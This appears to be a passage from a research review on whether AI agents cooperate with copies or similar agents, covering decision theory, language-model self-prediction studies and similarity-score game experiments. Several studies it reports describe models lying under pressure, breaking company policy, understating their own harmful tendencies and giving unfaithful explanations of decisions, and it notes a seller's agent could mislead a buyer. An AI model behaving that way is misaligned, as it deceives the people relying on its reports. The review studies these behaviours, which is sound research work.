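The oracle can avoid paradoxes because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. If it instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

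Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. With such an oracle, the list of hypotheses can include universes whose inhabitants use the oracle to reason about each other, so the list contains the agents themselves. This avoids an endless chain of predictions about predictions because the oracle's answers are already consistent with one another. The Google team also designed a second oracle, which answers questions about the agents' own prediction model. It is closer to the standard theory of ideal prediction, but agents that use it must share the same starting beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

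Nobody can build these ideal agents because no computer can do the calculations they require. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, which gives them what the team calls "precomputed consistency." Two trading agents from different companies share nothing like this oracle. A neural network could imitate an embedded agent, but the team expects it would probably lose the grain of truth. Whether the benefits would fade gradually or collapse is an open question.

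### Is a matching choice a reason to cooperate?

The calculation with p uses evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists accept the probabilities but deny that they are a reason to cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis made this argument in 1979, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents it using a person and their psychological twin. The two choose in separate rooms without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. Neither choice can affect the other, and each person gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1,000 each.

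*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) represents this reasoning as a diagram, with arrows running from common causes, such as both players having studied decision theory at college, to each player's decision. Before comparing its options, a causal reasoner removes the arrows leading to its own decision, as if something outside the diagram had set it. In the resulting diagram, its decision carries no information about the other player's.

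An embedded agent could reason this way too. It would have the same beliefs about itself and its partner, but it wouldn't update them on the action it was considering. In the example with a 60% chance of a copy, it would put the partner's chance of cooperating at 50% and defect. It would defect even if it were certain that its partner was a copy. Predicting itself therefore makes cooperation rational for an agent only if it also uses an evidential decision rule.

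The Google team gives two reasons for adopting the evidential rule. It opens new routes to cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow an action rather than what the action would cause. Both are good reasons to study evidential agents. But the first won't persuade a causal theorist, who thinks cooperating with a copy is a mistake, and the theorems can't settle whether it is, because they assume the evidential rule.

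The team also argues more directly that treating a decision as an intervention from outside makes sense when the agent is outside the system it models. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in its universe, so removing the arrows discards information about that universe.

A causal theorist can agree that deliberation is part of the world but still hold that predicting something is different from causing it. Carrying a lighter is evidence of a higher risk of lung cancer, since smokers carry lighters, but throwing the lighter away doesn't lower the risk. A defender of the evidential view can reply that people usually know whether they smoke, so they learn nothing new about their risk by throwing away a lighter. An agent facing its copy, however, doesn't know what their shared reasoning will conclude until it chooses.

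On this reply, the case for cooperation depends on the agent not knowing what its partner has done. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the same point about a puzzle in which a predictor fills two boxes according to what it expects a person to choose. If the person can see what is in the boxes, the choice gives no further information about the contents. In the swap, an evidential agent that has already seen its partner send its object will keep its own, because keeping it yields 3 and sending it yields 2.

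Defenders of cooperation often point out that two evidential twins get 2 each in the swap, while two causal twins get nothing. Causal theorists answer that the causal twins were in a worse position, because each had a partner that was going to defect, and 0 is the best payoff available against such a partner. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce among those who defend defecting against a perfect copy, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit among those who reject it. It argues for cooperation on the grounds that the two actions are guaranteed to match.

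Other writers have tried to give cooperation a stronger justification. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed "dependency equilibria," which inspired the Google team's equilibria, and defended them with a theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes. The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends the evidential view with cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices at different times.

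The two sides come closer to agreeing if the agent can choose before anyone copies it. Suppose a causal reasoner can fix its rule for the swap before its developer makes two copies of it. Its choice causes what both copies do, so it prefers the rule that gives each of them 2. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011; unrelated to the company) uses a similar argument to defend treating copies' decisions as linked. It concedes that a causal theorist could object to the link, but replies that any agent would want others, including its own future copies, to act this way. The theories still disagree about what a copy should do once the game has begun.

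Yudkowsky and Soares offer a third theory, in which an agent chooses the output that would be best if its decision procedure produced it everywhere the procedure is running. Twins that follow this theory cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the idea to partners whose decisions are only 80% correlated, by giving the partner an 80% chance of cooperating if the agent does. Against a partner that doesn't share its procedure, such as a causal reasoner, the agent defects. However, the theory has to specify what would be true if a fixed calculation had produced a different result, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this. Embedded agents avoid the problem because they are unsure which procedure they are running, so they can treat each possible output as evidence.

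### From ideal agents to working ones

Researchers have begun to build agents that resemble the ideal ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for relying on fixed, often inconsistent assumptions about how a partner learns. The website HyperAI describes their agents as a practical approximation of embedded Bayesian agents. Each agent plans with a neural network that has learned to predict sequences from the agent's history, including its own actions.

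A follow-up to the theory, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), reports cooperation in practice among agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. When these agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas, they consistently settled into stable cooperation, although classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The paper attributes this to similarity inference, in which an agent works out that its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as a sign of what the partner will do.

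This looks very different from the near-constant defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in newer language models when no contract or similar device was available. The difference may be due to how the agents chose. Tewolde and colleagues asked language models for a decision, and a model can answer with the textbook argument for defecting. An agent that uses a model to forecast what follows each of its actions, then picks the action with the best forecast, is an evidential reasoner by design, regardless of what the model would recommend if asked.

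Stable cooperation alone doesn't show that similarity inference produced it. Agents that expect to meet again also have an incentive to keep each other's goodwill, and an agent that falsely believes its partner copies its moves would behave the same way. An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing the prospect of future dealings, keeping the payoffs fixed, and varying only how alike the two agents are.

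## How well do language models know themselves, and does self-modelling make them easier to predict?

The embedded agents in the previous section can learn to forecast their own actions because the theory gives them unlimited computing power and the right hypotheses, which language models lack. Language models can describe how they would behave, but their training text includes a great deal about how AI systems behave, so a plausible description may have little to do with the model itself. Researchers therefore compare a model's forecasts with its actions, or give it a task that it can do well only by using knowledge about itself.

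### Predicting one's own answer

The simplest test of a model's self-knowledge is to ask how it would respond to a prompt, then give it that prompt in a separate conversation and compare the answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a property of their response, because a model asked for the whole response could just answer the prompt without predicting anything. For example, they might ask for the second letter of the next word the model would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

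At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of questions not used in its training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

If the model had learned all of this from the examples, a second model trained on the same examples should predict it equally well. But GPT-4o trained on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. In the other direction, Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly narrowed the gap.

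Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same records would lack. A self-model can be accurate without privileged access, since a forecast can be right whatever its source. But an agent needs privileged access to know more about its own next move than a partner who has studied its record.

The success was limited to short answers. Models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, for example when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training also didn't make models clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves, the closest the experiments came to cooperation.

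### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general?

Later work has mostly weakened the case for privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but attributes this to the concepts each has learned and denies that the results show any awareness of their own processing. If resemblance is the explanation, the advantage should extend to an agent's near-copies, which would help two instances of one model with different instructions predict each other.

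*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the labels had no connection to the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction on a wider range of behaviour. An AI agent searched for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their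 own behaviour, which improved their predictions substantially, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on each other's records, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test. They measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did things such as abandoning a correct answer, lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy, then compared several ways of predicting these rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the model's behaviour across situations, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

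| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models therefore predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because in the tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, most of the variation that Blandfort and Pawar could measure reliably was specific to each model. The larger models were somewhat better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

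The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about a generic agent, was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. None of the nine tests was a game between agents, but the result suggests that an agent's prediction that it won't defect shouldn't reassure its partner.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own records. The models got better at the kind of prediction they practised, but the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. More encouragingly, Binder and colleagues had found that after they trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's answers, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

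The difference may lie in what the models had to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single answer in one pass through its network, so training can teach it to report something about that answer, but no single pass contains information about how often the model does something across many situations. If they are right, an agent might predict its move in the current swap without knowing how often it defects in general. Reporting a decision also seems harder than making one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, a model's ability to report faithfully on its decisions lags far behind its ability to make them, then appears suddenly.

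### Acting on self-knowledge

Animals can't say what they know, so psychologists watch whether an animal skips questions it is likely to get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model answers each hard question itself or hands it to a teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. The model has already seen how well the teammate does on similar questions. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should hand over the questions on which its own chance of being right is below 60%. To do this, the model needs some sense of its own confidence, without having to describe it.

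Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions alone, then checked whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. Some questions look hard to anyone, so the analysis controlled for clues such as topic and length. Many models still delegated better than chance, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation between a model's earlier success and its decision to answer was 0.3. For models that reveal the probabilities they assign to possible answers, Ackerman also compared their decisions with their uncertainty, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

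Almost all the models also delegated more to stronger teammates, but some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that GPT-4.1 delegated too little and Grok 3 too much. An agent can therefore have a useful signal about itself and still be a poor teammate because it sets the wrong threshold for acting on that signal.

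The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer to a particular question. Ackerman gives a model a question it has answered before, tells it that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the old answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. New wording alone can change a model's answer, so Ackerman also runs a comparison, telling the model only that its response was lost.

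Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though the effect was again modest. In the interim report, four models that changed an answer switched to their original second choice between 44% and 73% of the time, so they weren't just picking implausible options. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, also became less certain of their answers, so they may have succeeded by choosing more randomly. Of the explanations Ackerman tested, only self-modelling fitted the results of OpenAI's GPT models.

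### Knowing what one doesn't know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a single game to compare models' knowledge of themselves with their knowledge of others. The model plays on a team with B against C and D. It reads a story in which players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell a player what is there, or pass. Asking or telling incurs a half-point penalty, while passing has no penalty.

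In the self-knowledge task, the model must answer. If it was in the room at the end, it knows the contents and should pass. If it left while others stayed, someone could have moved the object, so it should ask B. In the corresponding task about its teammate, B must answer. The model should tell B the contents if someone switched them while B was out, and otherwise pass. Two other tasks test whether the model can tell true beliefs from false ones, and teammates from opponents.

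Ackerman tested 28 models ten times on each of 26 types of scenario, and ten people once on each. The people did well on all four tasks. When models had to act without reasoning first, the newest ones matched people at modelling others, but none did notably better than chance at modelling itself. The table shows averages for seven of the more capable models. The right-hand column shows results when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed.

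| Task, without reasoning | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model itself know? | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Does its teammate know? | 89.3% | 98.1% |

Five of the seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored exactly 50% on the self-knowledge task, the same as a model that always passed. They understood the rules well enough to act correctly once they had the list, but had trouble working out from the story that their own information might be out of date. Six models did little better when Ackerman simply asked whether they knew the contents for certain, answering correctly 61.5% of the time. They were right about their teammate 95% of the time.

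The rules made clear that the story leaves out whatever happens in the room while the player is outside, and people applied this rule to themselves without difficulty. This weakens one possible excuse for the models, which is that readers normally assume nothing important happened if the narrator doesn't mention it.

Models did much better when they reasoned before acting. With reasoning, several recent models matched people on the self-knowledge task, and the best were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Models often write out who saw what as they reason, which gives them much the same information as Ackerman's list. They also tended to do better when they called themselves "I" than when they kept the story's "you", although models that used "I" very heavily often just insisted that they knew the answer.

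So a model can track what its partner knows without applying the same logic to itself, and its self-knowledge can depend on whether its operator lets it reason first. But this game tests how well a model understands its own position, and an agent could understand that perfectly and still misjudge its own habits. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, reasoning helped some models predict behaviour from the test questions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general.

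### Explaining oneself to others

A model that can explain its decisions may be easier for its partner to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested this with 18 models that made decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors.

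A model's explanations of its own decisions also helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decisions, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found none. The two experiments measure different things, since Mayne and colleagues score explanations and Karvonen and colleagues score direct yes-or-no predictions. Resemblance could also explain Mayne and colleagues' result, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, and the system most likely to share a model's reasons is the model itself.

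Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The models had nothing to gain from misleading the predictors, but a seller's agent might gain from misleading a buyer when it explains its prices.

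### Does self-prediction make a network simpler?

Learning to predict itself might also make an agent simpler, and therefore easier for others to predict, even if the agent doesn't use or report what it knows about itself.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked for such a change in small networks that recognised handwritten digits, sorted photographs or judged whether film reviews were positive. Each network had a second job of predicting its own activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes an input. Training reduced a weighted sum of two errors:

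total error = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × average (predicted activation − actual activation)².

The prediction and the activations both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second error either by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. In the extreme case, a unit that always produces the same number is trivial to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the last layer, where more weights near zero mean that the network uses fewer of its inputs. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring so that all the networks they compared had the same shape. On all three tasks, self-predicting networks were simpler by both measures than networks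 trained only to classify, and raising w₂ usually made them simpler still. Accuracy changed little, except in the smallest digit networks, which failed to learn their main task when w₂ was too high.

The comparison networks had no second task, so the experiment can't show whether another task would have worked as well as self-prediction. Premakumar and colleagues propose that simpler networks would be easier for other agents to predict, but they didn't test this. Binder and colleagues similarly considered whether training a language model to predict itself might have made its behaviour more predictable. They adjusted their test prompts so that answers varied about as much before and after training, and their results held. This supports their conclusion about self-knowledge but doesn't show whether the training made the models simpler.

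### Attention schemas

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention determines which parts of an input influence the result. An attention schema is a simplified model of one's own attention. Some neuroscientists think people have one and use it to understand each other. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary evidence that schemas also help artificial agents coordinate.

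*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested whether an attention schema makes a network better at reading other networks' attention, makes its own attention easier to read, or both. A "sender" network sorted pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. The researchers recorded its attention and scrambled half of the records. A "receiver" network then learned to tell real records from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

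| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The sender's schema mattered much more than the receiver's. It accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy that the receiver's schema didn't explain, compared with 9% for the receiver's schema on the same measure. Networks with and without schemas were equally good at sorting pictures and at learning to sort new ones, so the schema hadn't simply made the networks more capable.

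But the networks with schemas could also switch off some of their attention scores, and the researchers recorded the scores after this step. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern full of zeros. Researchers could measure how much self-prediction contributed by comparing these networks with others that switch off scores but don't predict their own attention.

In a second task, pairs of networks coloured in a picture over many turns. Each network could see what both had already coloured, but not what its partner was about to colour. The reward rose with the number of newly coloured pixels and fell sharply when both networks picked the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. Pairs with two schemas therefore earned about 16% more than pairs with none, and overlapped about 6% less.

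In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more pixels as training went on, while its partner with a schema coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made a network easier for its partner to predict, which fits the first experiment. But a network that colours little also leaves its partner more room to colour, so the pattern doesn't prove that either network was predicting the other.

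Both networks in a pair received the same reward, so neither could gain by exploiting a predictable partner. Farrell and colleagues expect that being easy to understand would be a disadvantage when agents compete. In the swap, being predictable helps an agent only if its partner can see that its cooperation depends on the partner's own, as FairBot's does. The colouring task can't show whether an agent would come to adopt such a rule by learning to predict itself.

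## Do language models cooperate because they see themselves in their partner?

An agent that predicts itself badly might still cooperate if it has reason to think its partner will choose as it does. An operator could tell it that its partner runs on the same model, or it could infer that they are similar from what its partner writes and does. Researchers could also measure how similar two models are, with or without telling them the result. Experimenters have tried all three approaches on language models, with quite different results.

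### A similarity score in a one-shot game

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. They told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They explained that this meant how similarly the two reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. They had tried saying only that the model and its partner were "X% similar", but models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. They also told each model to maximise its own points and that its partner had the same information. In this first experiment, the researchers chose the percentage themselves.

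As in CoopEval, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time without such information. When given a score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

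GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout and cooperated only a little more as the score rose. Each figure comes from ten decisions, so small differences mean little, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating is too large to be chance.

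The prompt's wording influenced the models as well as the similarity score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt told them that a score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers described the same similarity as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Gemini hardly changed.

### How high the score has to be

Kundu and colleagues propose a "b-similarity equilibrium" for agents that reason about similarity. Both players start with the same strategy. A player considering a switch assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise keep the old strategy. The players are in equilibrium if neither expects to do better by switching. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the players must be using whichever shared strategy is best for both.

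If both agents in the swap are defecting, each gets 0. An agent that considers cooperating expects 2 with probability b and −1 otherwise, an average of 3b − 1, so switching is worthwhile if b is above 1/3. If both are cooperating, each gets 2. An agent that considers defecting expects 0 with probability b and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 3b, which is less than 2 if b is above 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/3.

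This agrees with the earlier threshold of 2/3 for p, the probability that the partner matches the agent's move, because b equals 2p − 1.

The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. Cooperating costs a player 1 in both games, but it gives the partner 3 in the swap and only 2 in Kundu and colleagues' game, so their threshold is 1/2. In their game, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. When the researchers raised the benefit to 5 and then 10, the threshold fell to 1/5 and 1/10, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold unchanged, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior.

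A score of 80% could still mean two things. A model might assume that its partner mirrors it 80% of the time and otherwise defects. In the researchers' game, cooperating is then better at any score above 50%. Or it might assume that its partner does the opposite the other 20% of the time, which makes cooperating better only above 75%. In one run, Claude used the second reading and valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4. With scores in steps of 10, models should cooperate fully from 60% under the first reading and from 80% under the second. The six models reached full cooperation within that range. Most of their written calculations used the first reading. When Gemini reasoned at greater length, its switch to cooperating settled at 50%.

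The equilibrium also limits how far near-copies' payoffs can fall below the best they could get from a shared strategy. In a two-player game, each player's shortfall is at most (1 − b) times the gap between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. But some games have no such equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give a variant of rock-paper-scissors that has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

Similarity scores worked much less well with three players. Each player could put one unit into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Gemini still cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. The threshold for cooperation in Kundu and colleagues' equilibrium is still 1/2. They point out that if each partner has a 50% chance of following, both follow only 25% of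 the time, but this doesn't make cooperation less worthwhile here, because each contributor adds the same amount to the pool. The drop in cooperation therefore seems to come from the models' trouble with the reasoning rather than from the game itself.

### Why identical agents can still defect

To see why models cooperated, Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the models' written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Pursuing one's own payoff was an important justification at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, models increasingly used Hofstadter's argument that players who reason alike will choose alike, which appeared in up to 96% of cases. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced a decision, but the models' responses to the changed payoffs also support the explanation that they mostly cooperated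 because they judged it best for themselves.

When GPT-5.4 mini was told that its partner was 100% similar to it, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the partner did, and that the partner would reason the same way and defect too. This prediction is accurate for both itself and a copy. Gemini predicts that a copy of itself would cooperate, which is also accurate. Like the causal and evidential twins, the two models differ only in whether they treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's.

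At 80% similarity, Claude sometimes calculated what each move would imply about its partner. At 100%, it argued that identical players would both recognise defection as the dominant move. The experiment doesn't test why, but perhaps Claude reaches that argument more easily when told the players are identical, and is more likely to calculate when given a figure like 80%.

Researchers have also asked models directly about the two decision theories. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is informative about similar agents, such as its copies. 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, for example about what a given theory recommends, and the other 130 ask for the model's own view. Kundu and colleagues used a related set of questions, including one about a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies in which one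 moves first but the other can't see its choice.

More capable models tend to favour the evidential answers. Kundu and colleagues trace this finding to a 2025 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and others, and note that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, future models may respond more strongly to evidence that they resemble their partners. But the correlation doesn't explain where the preference comes from or settle the philosophical dispute, since a model could become better at reasoning and still pick up its preference from its training text. A model may also answer a puzzle about copies one way and play a game for points another way.

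### Being told that the partner is the same model

A model given only its partner's name has to infer how alike the two are. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so for each point a player contributed, it lost 0.2 points and its partner gained 0.8. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model in some games that it was playing "another AI agent" and in others, falsely, that it was playing itself.

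The table shows how much this false information changed the average contribution per round, depending on the instructions that both players had.

| | Told to prioritise collective welfare | Told to maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Models with cooperative instructions gave less when they thought they were playing themselves, and models with selfish instructions gave more. For every model except Llama, the gap was already two or three points in the first round, before either player had seen how the other behaved. The models rarely mentioned playing themselves in their reasoning, so the cause is unclear. Long and Teplica suspect it has to do with models' knowledge of their own capabilities, since some models wrote that both players could reason equally well.

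The pattern also weakened when the researchers repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without naming the partner again in each round and without asking for reasoning. The largest average change was only 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave less when told they were playing themselves.

In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Claude with cooperative instructions and Qwen3 with selfish instructions each gave up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing with copies of themselves. Llama with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that their partners are copies affects how much some models give, but it doesn't reliably make them cooperate.

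In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) truthfully told 13 models that their partner was the same model, then had them play a range of games once each, without communicating. On their scoring scale, −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 is the best joint outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5, and most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. But no model played against a partner it believed to be different, so these scores don't show how much the shared identity contributed. A model that cooperates half the time with anyone, as GPT-4o does, would also score about 0.5 in a game like the swap.

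The experiment is more informative about games in which the players should choose different actions. Several of the smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because two copies tended to reason their way to the same action. Copies that know they think alike can do better by each tossing a coin, which makes them differ half the time in a game with two actions. The models could have done this because they answered with probabilities, but many favoured one action. Being alike therefore helps agents match but makes it harder for them to take different roles.

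*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. It separated identity from likeness by varying whether a model could expect its partner to reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Apparent self-recognition in such games therefore seems to be an inference about how the partner will choose. This may help explain why a name alone has such mixed effects, since each model has to decide what the name implies. Instructions to be "rational" also had opposite effects on different model families, which would be expected if the families differ on what rationality requires.

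### Likeness that nobody mentions

Models may also cooperate better with similar partners without knowing about the similarity. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested all 276 pairs of 23 models, including each model paired with itself. They compared the models' internal activity on the same texts, using a measure that is high when texts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. The models then played four games that the researchers count as cooperative.

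In one game, a model had to guess a partner's secret word from its first letter and a one-word hint. The most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words correctly than the least similar ones, after adjusting for differences between individual models. In another game, each model started with $100 and, in each of five rounds, could contribute to a pot that grew by 30% and was shared equally. A rise in similarity from 0 to 1 predicted that players would end with 35% more money. More similar pairs also did better at dividing a dollar, and slightly better at a game in which each player picks a number and tries to match two-thirds of the average.

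The word game involves no conflict of interest, so its result reflects how well models understand a partner, not how willing they are to help it. The game with the pot is closer to the swap, because each dollar contributed returned only 65 cents to the player who gave it. In the three games with numerical choices, however, the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round. Similar models may have found each other easier to follow, which wouldn't require a model to represent itself. The link was strongest for similarity in the early layers of the networks, which Potter and colleagues interpret as a shared grounding in words and their meanings.

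The researchers checked whether the effect was due to pairs that were copies of the same model, came from the same family or were similar in size. After they controlled for these factors, similarity remained the strongest predictor, but its effect was small. Going from the least to the most similar pair raised scores by 0.06 standard deviations. Models from the same family weren't always similar, and the least similar pair was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of the same model.

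### Do models check whether the likeness is real?

A similarity score is useful only if it carries information about the decision. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models consider this by telling five of them that the score came from a particular test. Some tests were relevant, such as one comparing how the two agents played this game. Others compared personality, moral choices or career interests. In two control tests, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score measured how often the results matched. The prompt encouraged the models to think hard about how important the test was.

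The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on coins and dice, and GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting whatever the score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the random results matched perfectly. Kundu and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Gemini and Claude, at least, seem to have responded more to being told they were similar to their partner than to any evidence of it.

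The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones. They gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests and measured how often the models' answers agreed. They also showed each model another model's answers and reasoning, and asked it to rate how similar it was to that model. The model doing the rating couldn't see its own answers, so it had to rely on some idea of how it would have responded.

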